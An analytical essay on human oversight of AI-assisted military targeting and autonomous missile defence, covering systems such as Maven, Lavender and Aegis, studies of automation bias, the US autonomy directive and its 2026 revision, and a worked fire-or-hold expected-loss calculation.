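Suppose staff spend 30 minutes on each target, 25 preparing the file and five checking it, and software cuts the preparation to one minute. If the number of staff stays the same, the number of targets determines how much time they have to check each one, and so which side is right.

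| Targets compared with before | Staff time per target | Time left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 30 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Three times as many | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Five times as many | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Ten times as many | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |

A commander could therefore triple the number of targets and still give each one almost twice as much checking as before. At five times the old number, each target would get the same amount of checking as before. Beyond that, using the software would reduce human scrutiny of each target, even if the software worked perfectly.

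*Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from the NATO-linked Joint Air Power Competence Centre, proposes raising capacity more than ten-fold without adding human targeteers. RUSI mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or about one every 29 seconds.

Militaries have a serious reason to want such numbers. JAPCC argues that NATO might have to strike hundreds of targets a day in a war against an equally strong opponent, and that it cannot do so now. If those targets are guns and launchers firing at allied troops, striking them sooner saves lives.

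Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web, which would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across its armed forces, has made the disagreement public. One of its principles is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI thinks this misunderstands what safeguards are for. It argues that safeguards add steps, so they can't speed up targeting even when they are automated.

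RUSI is right about a check that comes last and finds nothing wrong, but an early check can save time by removing bad targets before anyone works on them. Suppose that ten of every 100 proposed targets are invalid and that each takes 30 minutes of later work. If a one-minute check of each target finds all ten, the checking takes 100 minutes and saves 300. A safeguard can also save time by replacing a slower one, as when software searches the no-strike list in a second. The British principle is reasonable if it means designing checks like these, but dangerous if it means dropping any check that takes longer than the rest of the process, because judging proportionality will often take longer.

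Some military practitioners told RUSI that they doubted the need for such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards. They argued that Britain's enemies do not feel bound by the same rules, so slowing down creates an unacceptable risk. People who hold this view will not check more just because their software is faster. Output goals will not encourage more checking either. Slides from the British programme set a goal of "XX targets in XX time", and staff judged by that number have good reason to use the time saved to raise it.

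Experience at Central Command suggests that automation also creates more work for reviewers. Lyngaas reports that Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led the command before Cooper, said the difficulty of gathering and analysing data had limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan. Data analysis and then AI removed much of that limit, and the command built a system that could strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. But it then needed more people to review and approve potential targets. Kurilla's account supports the critics' view that the added capacity went towards striking more targets, though it also shows that the command still expected people to approve them.

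### Did early use of Maven protect civilians?

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of the Maven software reduced civilian harm. The US military introduced the software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017 and has kept secret which strikes it assisted.

One of those strikes took place in October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review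 after the broadcaster NPR investigated the strike, but never released the review's results.

If Barakat's account is correct, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. But the detection did not show who was inside, and it gave the commander one more thing to identify during a raid. Without Maven, the men might have driven past unnoticed, but so might a real attacker, which is why the commander would want the software.

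Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction, but Maven may not be the cause, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may have changed over the same years. To find out whether Maven made individual strikes more or less dangerous to civilians, researchers would need to compare similar strikes with and without it, and the military would have to disclose which strikes used it.

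### Which checks can software run by itself?

Software is best at checks that follow a fixed rule. It can measure the distance from the aim point to every site on the no-strike list, calculate the age of the newest image, or confirm that a damage estimate is on file and that the person approving the strike has the authority to do so. Each check takes about a second, so it would fit even into a ten-minute window.

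Much of the technology already exists. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of Maven's developer Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars and other sources. Palantir says the product can automatically notify staff when a condition they have chosen is met. Staff could, for example, choose to be notified when nobody has looked at an image of the target from the past 90 days.

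Automated legal checks find missing steps more reliably than bad reasoning. A program can confirm that someone has recorded a military purpose for a building, but it is harder to judge whether the evidence for that purpose is convincing. A language model might help by checking what a lawyer would check, such as how old a report is or whether two sources are really the same one. But if the same model drafted the file, it may miss its own mistakes, so a reviewer should use a different model or, better, different evidence.

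RUSI says that armed forces can build civilian-protection tools into their targeting software, but that it is unclear when, or whether, they use them. It also expects the tools' usefulness to vary greatly with the available data and with how much the organisation cares about the law. The warnings before Minab were reportedly bypassed, which shows why the organisation's attitude to the law matters.

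### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants. It uses data such as phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that the system had at one stage marked 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

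Israel also uses a companion system, Gospel, to find targets such as buildings and tunnels. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel says a human must approve any lethal or destructive action based on Gospel, and has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers using Lavender had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept.

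Israel's assurance about human approval, even if it covers Lavender too, doesn't contradict the officer, because a 20-second approval is still a human approval. A stronger challenge to his account is the explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer, in which the main decision is the commanders' choice of threshold. But the two explanations are compatible, because a lower threshold puts more doubtful names on the list, and those names most need careful checking. Without records of how long officers spent on each case, outsiders can't tell whether 20 seconds was normal or one man's habit during one part of the war.

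At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person. At five minutes each, it would take 3,083 hours, which 20 reviewers working eight-hour days could complete in about 19 days. At thirty minutes each, it would take them about 116 days. The war lasted far longer than that, so a large intelligence service could easily have spent five minutes reviewing every name.

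Once someone had located a particular man, staff may have had to act quickly because he could move. That would justify a quick check of where he was and who was with him, but not of whether he was a militant, which staff could have settled earlier. Checking only that a target was male would have caught few mistakes, because a man wrongly listed as a militant would pass.

### Do hurried people accept bad advice?

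Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for both. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

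Each participant had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. The time limit was either seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, participants then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

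The main comparison covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful person could tell whether the advice was right. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of these rounds and cadets in 3.9 per cent, but both figures include rounds in which the advice was correct. After adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI, the public followed wrong advice about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent.

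The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how reliable the adviser was said to be. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in training. The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers.

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds for both groups. This figure is probably too high, because they count people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Their comparison includes 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to count cadets as rejecting good advice even when they were right from the start and the AI then agreed with them.

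The results are encouraging for military training, but they only partly apply to combat. The cadets were rested students, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The two groups also differed in more than training. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, though the adjusted comparison accounts for this difference. The researchers did not test whether people with more time were better at resisting bad advice.

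Two features of the design may have made automation bias look rarer than it would be in a strike cell. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, while an officer using a nomination system sees the machine's suggestion first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so participants had no long record of success to make them complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations may therefore be less likely to question the next one than a cadet who has seen four.

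The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. These could matter just as much in targeting, where staff may take a screen with no warnings as proof that nobody lives nearby.

### Do people feel responsible when the software narrows their choices?

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied software that removes options it classifies as unsafe. They asked 274 people to watch ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the screen offered six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI greyed out zero, two, four or five of them. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last video every action led to a crash.

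People left with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those left with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. The single-option group also chose faster and made better decisions, which isn't surprising, because until the last video the AI always left the correct action available. Removing only some of the bad options did not measurably improve decisions.

This suggests that a targeting screen with one recommended strike and an "approve" button may make the officer feel less responsible for the result, although the officer's legal responsibility is unchanged. It is plausible that people who feel less responsible also check less, but Faas and colleagues did not test this.

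Participants in the study rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. This makes the experiment closer to missile defence, where holding fire may let people die, than to a strike on a fixed building, where rejecting the strike is usually a real choice that does little harm. The participants were also members of the public with no duty to anyone on the ground, whereas a trained officer might feel responsible even with one button.

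### When does extra time help most?

*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study of ambulance crews, summarises earlier experiments which suggest that extra time is more useful at some points in a decision than at others. People rely more on an AI's suggestion if they had little time to look at the problem before the suggestion appeared. If they have enough time afterwards, they evaluate the suggestion better and follow it blindly less often.

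A strike cell could apply both findings. An analyst could watch the video for a minute and write down what it shows before the software displays its label. The analyst would then need time to compare the two. If all the minutes the software saves go to a later step, such as briefing the commander, they will do little to reduce automation bias.

Ambulance crews, like strike cells, work in teams under pressure, and people may die if they are slow. But a paramedic can usually see and touch the patient, while targeting staff often look at the same blurred video as the software, so more time may help them less. In Uruzgan, the drone crew watched for over three hours and only became more confident in their mistake.

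Hou and colleagues also describe an experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient under high stress. They still carried out the checklist steps they had rehearsed, but they communicated less well and remembered less of the case afterwards. This is a reason to make the most important checks part of the drill, because a tired officer is more likely to complete a practised step than to think of a good question.

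### What does a warning need?

Hurried people soon stop reading warnings that are nearly always wrong. In the earlier illustration, five of 500 outdated target entries are now civilian buildings. If every old entry carried an alert, only one alert in 100 would be right, and staff who needed ten minutes to investigate each would face 83 hours of work. If software instead compared the entries with recent images and public maps, and flagged four of the five civilian buildings along with ten harmless entries, staff could investigate all 14 alerts in 2 hours and 20 minutes, and more than one in four would be right.

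The second system misses one civilian building, so the old entries still need a slower review before anyone strikes them, but staff can use the system to decide where to start. Its designers could make it more sensitive to catch the fifth building, but it would then raise more false alarms. Those extra alarms are usually acceptable for a fixed target. When troops are under fire, the software should interrupt only for the most serious signs, such as a match with the no-strike list.

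A warning should also give a reason that someone can check. An analyst who sees only "Data out of date" has to work out what might be wrong. If the warning is "Public maps show a school here; our record lists a barracks", the analyst knows what to check and might settle it in a minute by comparing two dated photographs. Hou and colleagues note that health workers are more likely to use systems whose output they can compare with their own knowledge, and often disregard tools that seem cumbersome. But Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so a long paragraph of confident prose may do more harm than good.

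Even a good warning is useless if nobody has time to investigate it. A commander could reserve the first two minutes the software saves on each dynamic strike for investigating warnings, and give the person responsible no other task during that time. The commander should also decide in advance what happens if a warning goes unanswered. For example, an urgent strike might go ahead unless the warning concerns a protected site.

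Officers need the same protected time to answer a confirmation prompt. If they have to click "confirm" on every strike, clicking soon becomes a habit. Requiring them to enter something they can only find by looking, such as the date of the latest image or the nearest civilian building, would reveal more about whether they checked. If each answer took 30 seconds, 1,000 targets a day would add just over eight hours of work, or one extra person on one shift.

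## At machine speed, can a system do anything beyond obeying preset limits?

A defence that has to act within seconds can do more than fire or hold fire, but only if people have prepared the other responses in advance. It can compare readings from two sensors, jam a drone before shooting at it, or fire once and check the result. It can't wait for a person to answer a question. A missile flying at 850 metres a second travels 6.8 kilometres in the eight seconds a sailor might need to notice a prompt, read it and reply, but only about 43 metres in the 50 milliseconds a computer might need to compare two sensors.

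### What people set in advance

The US Navy's Aegis combat system can run an engagement with more or less human involvement. In the 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes four modes.

| Mode | What the system does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks contacts | Direct the engagement and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Carries out part of the engagement | Direct the rest and fire |
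| Auto SM | Prepares most of the engagement | Act before anything fires |
| Auto-Special | Fires at contacts that match the crew's rules | Nothing, but the crew can stop it |

Crews write the rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, using things the ship can measure, such as a contact's speed, height, direction and IFF reply. For example, a crew could let the system fire by itself at very fast contacts just above the sea and require approval for everything else. In Auto-Special, a supervised autonomous mode, the system selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches. The crew can change the rules or block all firing, but nobody has to approve individual shots.

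Phalanx, a ship's last layer of defence, is a rapid-fire gun with its own radars. It can search for targets, track them, fire and detect whether it has hit. It shoots at missiles within a kilometre or two. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, and one at 850 metres a second covers it in less than two. The crew therefore has to decide beforehand whether the gun may fire by itself. A land version defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its rounds explode in the air if they miss, which reduces the danger to people below. Its operators need to know where friendly aircraft are.

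Israel's Iron Dome can also choose not to fire when a rocket is heading for open ground. Its radar tracks the rocket, and its computer predicts where it will land. People decide beforehand which places to protect, so the choice depends on their map. If the map shows an inhabited place as open ground, the system could fail to intercept a rocket heading there, even if the prediction is accurate. The method also works better against unguided rockets than against weapons that can turn late in flight.

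Defences against drone swarms combine jammers, guns, interceptors and, increasingly, lasers or microwaves. If 60 drones arrive over five minutes, a person or a machine has to decide whether to engage one every five seconds. Two people who each need ten seconds per drone could just keep up if neither ever had to recheck one. People are therefore likely to approve firing on a whole group of drones at once, or to approve an area in which the system may fire.

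### The US rule on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time frame, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this edition of the directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. But the directive defines an operator as a person, so approval from another computer would not count as operator input.

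When only seconds remain, a rule that lets a weapon at its limits either stop or ask for input in effect requires it to stop. The weapon must not continue until it has an answer, and by then the incoming missile may have hit.

A rule to stop at preset limits protects people only if the system can detect that it has reached one. If a missile defence system mistakes an airliner for a missile inside the permitted area and period, the limits won't prevent it from firing. The rule also doesn't specify how certain the identification must be.

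The limit on area is new. The 2012 edition limited only the duration of an engagement, as Scharre (2023) notes. Scharre also notes that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The newer wording is softer, though perhaps more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every battle. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite added explanations and procedures but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

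Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts several kinds of defence from this senior review:

- Operator-supervised systems that protect crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft, or bases with people on them, against time-critical or saturation attacks. These may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people.
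- Operator-supervised systems that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against such targets.
- Systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include many jammers.

These systems still need testing, a legal review and a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". The exemption for defending ships and bases makes sense because requiring individual approval could leave people undefended. But it doesn't distinguish between missiles and aircraft with people inside, although the consequences of mistakenly shooting them down are very different. For weapons that do need senior review, the deputy defence secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch wants the department to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent.

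The definitions also affect drone swarms. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or a specific group that an operator has selected, such as one flight of enemy aircraft. A general class, such as every drone of a certain model, does not count as a specific group. A weapon is therefore semi-autonomous if the operator selects 40 drones on a screen for it to attack, but autonomous if the operator lets it attack any similar drone that appears in the next hour. Either choice might take one click, but the second authorises attacks on targets that nobody has seen yet.

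The directive does not treat holding fire as automatically safe either. It calls for designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and explicitly rejects minimizing the risk by never engaging targets.

### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the memorandum also requires an annual review, the first fixed revision cycle since the policy began in 2012. In early December the 2023 edition still appeared to be the latest public version.

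The memorandum reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that updating the policy rapidly could put US and allied forces at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

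One argument for updating the policy often is that AI changes quickly and old definitions may not fit new weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* supports tighter definitions but not a full rewrite. It notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require a person to be involved. For those weapons, a new policy could remove the human step without changing the hardware.

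Suppliers have also tried to set limits. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon retaliated with "unprecedented coercive actions". Hegseth had ordered in January that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. A commander needs to know that a supplier's rule won't stop a defence from working, which is a reason to agree on the limits before buying the system, but it doesn't settle what those limits should be.

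### Responses that need no human answer

A system can carry out each of the following responses by itself if it has the right equipment and someone has authorised the response beforehand.

| Response | What the system does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Keeps tracking without firing | A real attacker gets closer |
| Jam first | Disrupts a drone's control or navigation signals | Some drones don't depend on those signals |
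| Fire once and look | Checks the result before firing again | The first shot may already have hit an innocent aircraft |
| Intercept later | Uses the extra seconds to collect radar readings | There may be no time for a second shot |
| Choose a less harmful intercept | Moves the interception away from people below | The safer point may offer a worse shot |
| Drop to a stricter mode | Stops automatic fire when a sensor or link fails | An enemy may cause the failure deliberately |
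| Log | Records the evidence and the action | It changes nothing during this engagement |

Jamming before shooting suits slow drones. If the system allows three seconds to see whether jamming works, a drone flying at 50 metres a second gets 150 metres closer. That matters little when the drone is five kilometres away, but at 300 metres it is half the remaining distance. Jamming won't stop a drone that steers by an onboard camera or a fibre-optic cable, and it may disrupt friendly equipment. It also isn't always a gentle response, because it can make a harmless drone crash.

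Checking whether the first interceptor hit before firing a second mainly saves interceptors. Suppose each shot has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. Two interceptors fired together leave a 4 per cent chance that the target survives. Firing the second only after a miss leaves the same chance but uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per target instead of two. This works only if there is enough time for a second shot. The check comes too late to prevent the first shot at a misidentified aircraft, but the pause may give someone a chance to stop the next one.

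Waiting for a later intercept leaves more time to find out whether the target is an innocent aircraft. But if the delay leaves time for only one interceptor instead of two, the chance that a real missile survives rises from 4 to 20 per cent. A system could calculate the last moment that still leaves time for two shots and keep checking until then, with little loss of protection. On the figures used earlier, this would be possible against a slow missile at the horizon but not against a fast one.

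Over land, it matters where a missile is intercepted because the debris can fall on people. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second is crossing a town, waiting five seconds moves the interception 1.5 kilometres along its path, and the debris might then fall in fields. To wait, the system needs a current map of where people are and must be sure that the missile isn't aimed at the town.

Software could apply the earlier rule for unreliable IFF by itself, switching to a stricter mode as soon as the equipment failed its self-test. In that mode, it would stop firing automatically at possible aircraft but would still fire at unmistakable missiles. The crew has to see the change at once, or it may believe that the ship is still defending itself against everything. Directive 3000.09 requires clear feedback on a system's status and a display that shows which actions are the operator's and which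 are the system's.

### Graded responses or finer limits?

A sceptic could say that none of this goes beyond obeying preset limits. On this view, a rule to hold fire at a climbing contact with a civilian code only narrows the definition of what the system may shoot. The system is sorting contacts into more categories, with outcomes people have already chosen, rather than reconsidering an order.

A system that pauses to look again is following a rule that someone else wrote, but so are many people. A sailor may send a radio warning because a checklist requires it, and the warning is still an intermediate step between firing at once and refusing to fire. A pause to look again could save the passengers of an unidentified aircraft, regardless of who wrote the rule that requires it.

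A more useful question is whether the response depends on evidence collected during the engagement. A no-fire zone applies whatever the radar shows, while a rule to look again when two sensors disagree applies only when there is a reason for doubt. The second kind of rule should be called a "graded response", even though a preset constraint authorises it.

The system has no way to act on a doubt that nobody foresaw. The intelligence officer in the Belgrade case became suspicious of the building even though no procedure required it. Software that compares only speed, height and IFF replies will not flag an apparent attack from the direction of its own aircraft carrier as odd unless someone has programmed it to check for that.

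Machine learning could narrow this gap, because a trained model might flag a contact as unlike anything in its training data even if no engineer had described that pattern. But someone would still have to decide beforehand what the system should do with a contact flagged as unfamiliar. If the model could hold fire on grounds nobody had set beforehand, the crew could not know when the system would defend them.

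Each extra response also needs testing. Directive 3000.09 requires tests for unanticipated emergent behaviour and, where the Pentagon's testing office directs, tailored tests for every new operating state. A system that can switch directly between any two modes has 20 possible switches with five modes and 90 with ten. A few well-tested responses are probably safer than many levels of caution, which may add untested ways to fail.

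### What should happen when nobody answers?

A system can still request help while it continues other tasks. An answer will often arrive in time for a drone first seen 20 minutes away, but usually not for a missile. Every request therefore needs a deadline and a default action for the system to take if no answer arrives by then.

A simple calculation compares the two defaults. Its letters have different meanings from those in the earlier formula for delay:

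- p is the chance that the contact is hostile.
- q is the chance that a hostile contact gets past the other defences if this weapon holds fire.
- S is the loss if it gets through.
- C is the loss from shooting down an innocent aircraft.

Holding fire causes a loss only if the contact is hostile and gets through, so the expected loss is p × q × S. Firing causes a loss if the contact is innocent, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. Holding is better when the first is smaller:

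pqS < (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p < C / (C + qS)

Suppose an innocent airliner would carry 290 people, roughly the number killed in the 1988 Iran Air case, and a successful attack would kill all 300 people on the ship. Then C is 290 and S is 300.

| Chance of getting past the other defences (q) | Hold if the chance that the contact is hostile is below |
|---|---|
| 1.0, no other defence | 0.49 |
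| 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 |

A ship should fire at a contact that is 60 per cent likely to be hostile if it has no other defence, but hold fire if other defences would stop half of such attacks. Layered defence therefore makes restraint less risky. A good close-range gun can protect airliners by letting the crew wait before using the ship's long-range missiles, provided that the gun is ready and the crew is willing to rely on it.

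A weapon that sometimes misses doesn't necessarily change the threshold. If it is equally likely to miss hostile and innocent aircraft, and a miss doesn't affect the other defences' chances, the benefit and the danger of firing shrink by the same fraction.

The chance that a flagged contact is hostile depends on how common hostile contacts are, as well as on the sensor. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 99 per cent of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. On a quiet day when one contact in 1,000 is hostile, a flagged contact is only about 9 per cent likely to be hostile, because innocent contacts are so much more numerous. During a raid in which half of all contacts are hostile, a flagged contact is 99 per cent likely to be hostile. Given the numbers in the table, the system should hold fire on the quiet day and fire during the raid, so a single default would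 be wrong in one of the two cases.

So the commander should set separate defaults for different situations and kinds of contact. The system might fire automatically on a very fast object five metres above the sea, which cannot be an airliner, but hold fire on a contact at airliner speed and height. The commander also has to switch back from the raid setting when a raid ends. Otherwise the system will go on treating every alarm as though half the contacts were hostile.

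### What the formula leaves out

The threshold depends heavily on what S includes. A missile hit rarely kills an entire crew. If S is 37, the number killed on USS Stark, and q is 0.2, the threshold for a possible airliner rises from 0.83 to about 0.98. But losing the ship might expose an aircraft carrier or a city behind it, which would make S much larger.

The value of C varies just as much. If the innocent possibility is a friendly jet with two people on board, C is 2. With S at 300 and q at 0.2, the threshold falls to about 0.03, so a ship following the formula would fire at a contact that was 95 per cent likely to be friendly. Few navies would accept that, and pilots would be reluctant to fly near such a ship. Counting only immediate deaths leaves out the loss of the aircraft, the damage to trust between units and the missions that pilots might then refuse. It would be better to protect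 friendly jets by making p more accurate, for example with a current list of returning aircraft.

The value of q may be wrong because defences share weaknesses. Two remaining layers that each stop 60 per cent of attacks would let 16 per cent through if they failed independently. If a single fault also had a 10 per cent chance of disabling both, about 24 per cent would get through. A large raid raises q further as interceptors run out. The system should therefore recalculate q during the battle instead of relying on a figure from a test against one missile.

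The estimate of p is the weakest part, since the same faulty radar that creates a false alarm may also supply the probability. A displayed estimate of "92 per cent hostile" is still in doubt if it depends on the IFF equipment working. Designers could compare past estimates with what the contacts turned out to be, but real attacks are rare, and conditions in the next war may differ.

The formula also treats the deaths of a passenger and a sailor as equal losses that can be traded against each other. The law does not treat them that way, and doubt about whether an aircraft is civilian is not permission to fire. A commander may also reasonably give special weight to passengers who have no part in the war, or to a crew the commander has a duty to protect. The calculation is best used to compare draft rules before a deployment, and it cannot establish that a particular shot would be lawful.

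### Can a person supervise at this speed?

Suppose a system announces a target ten seconds before firing, and the supervisor needs two seconds to notice, three to read the display, three to decide and one to press the stop button. That leaves one second to spare. If five targets appear together, the supervisor has only two seconds for each and can do little more than allow or stop the whole group.

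Directive 3000.09 defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets people end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether a missile defence system meets this definition depends on what it fires at. A person who stops it after it has fired one interceptor at a decoy has probably acted in time. But if it fires at an airliner, even the first shot may cause unacceptable damage, unless someone can make the interceptor miss or destroy it in flight.

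Admiral Cooper has said of AI targeting tools that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In automatic missile defence, this could mean that a person always decides when to switch the automatic mode on. It could not mean that a person approves every shot, because Auto-Special and the directive's exemptions allow weapons to fire without approval. Switching the mode on is a real decision that carries responsibility, but the person makes it before seeing the target.

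Several official phrases for human control do not specify how much time a supervisor must have, or whether control over the system's mode is enough without control over each shot. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional debate, compares them. Britain's defence ministry uses "context-appropriate human involvement", NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

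The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. It would allow others under strict limits on the kind of target and the area, duration and scale of use. They could be used only where there are no civilians, and with supervision that allows timely intervention. A ship that fires at missiles in an empty stretch of sea could meet most of these conditions. Meeting them would be much harder for a battery beside a working airport, although that may be where people most need protection from missiles.

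John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot system for the US Army, doubts that supervision by itself provides much control. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that people are poor at watching an automatic system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. Automation bias makes this worse. Armies also tend to assume that automation reduces the need for training, but Hawley thinks supervisors need more, including practice with situations where the system is wrong.

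Better training would help a crew choose the right mode, notice a failing sensor and stop a second mistaken shot, but it can't give a crew with five seconds to act any more time. Even a well-trained supervisor of a close-range gun will rarely control its individual shots. An army that cites the supervisor as its main protection against error is relying on the least dependable part of the arrangement.

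*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report by Scharre, offers a more practical measure, which is how much damage a weapon could do before a person could stop it. If a faulty system can launch an interceptor every three seconds and its supervisor needs 12 seconds to shut it down, it could launch four more in that time. A preset pause after two launches at aircraft-like contacts would reduce that to two. During a missile raid the pause could be fatal, so it should not apply to contacts that only a missile could produce.

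Pausing when a person may have something to add makes the supervisor more useful. Oliverio reports witnesses' concern that AI shortens the time available to intervene. Designers cannot lengthen a missile's flight, but they can decide which engagements must wait for a person and have the display show the two or three facts most likely to reveal a mistake.

### Could an enemy exploit hesitation?

If an enemy knows that a system pauses when it receives a civilian code, it can send that code. A missile flying at 850 metres a second travels 4.25 kilometres during a five-second pause, and almost 13 kilometres if the enemy can trigger the pause three times. An enemy might also jam a radio link because it knows that the defence holds fire when the link fails.

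This objection is strong against a rule that any doubt stops the weapon, but weaker against a narrower rule. A system could allow one pause per contact, only while time remains for a second shot, and only if the contact could physically be an airliner. To trigger the pause, an attacker would then have to fly at an airliner's speed and height, which would make it visible from much further away and give the defender more time. Some attackers would still accept being detected earlier, particularly if they were using drones, so the other layers of defence would have to be ready.

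If a link fails, the system should also respond differently to different targets. It could continue automatic defence against fast missiles but require stronger evidence before engaging possible aircraft. Keeping the exact settings secret and varying them would make them harder to exploit, though the crew and pilots flying near the system still have to know what to expect.

A system that always fires immediately removes one opportunity for deception but creates others. An enemy can send cheap decoys until the interceptors run out, or fly close to civilian traffic in the hope that the defender will shoot down an airliner.

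Commanders will find the right balance only if they record both the mistakes made by firing and those made by waiting. A memorandum of 5 November 2026 instructs officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The memorandum concerns approvals for equipment, not split-second decisions to fire, and unauthorised drones over US bases are a real problem. But if a similar log for automatic weapons counted only the dangers of waiting, it would push commanders to make the weapons fire sooner with each new setting.

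A fuller log would list every contact the system fired on or held fire on, and what each turned out to be. Suppose 198 of the 200 contacts it held fire on under one rule were innocent. The commander would know that p, the chance that a contact was hostile, had been about 1 per cent for that group, and could keep the rule with more confidence. If 40 had been hostile and several had got through, the rule would need changing before the next deployment.
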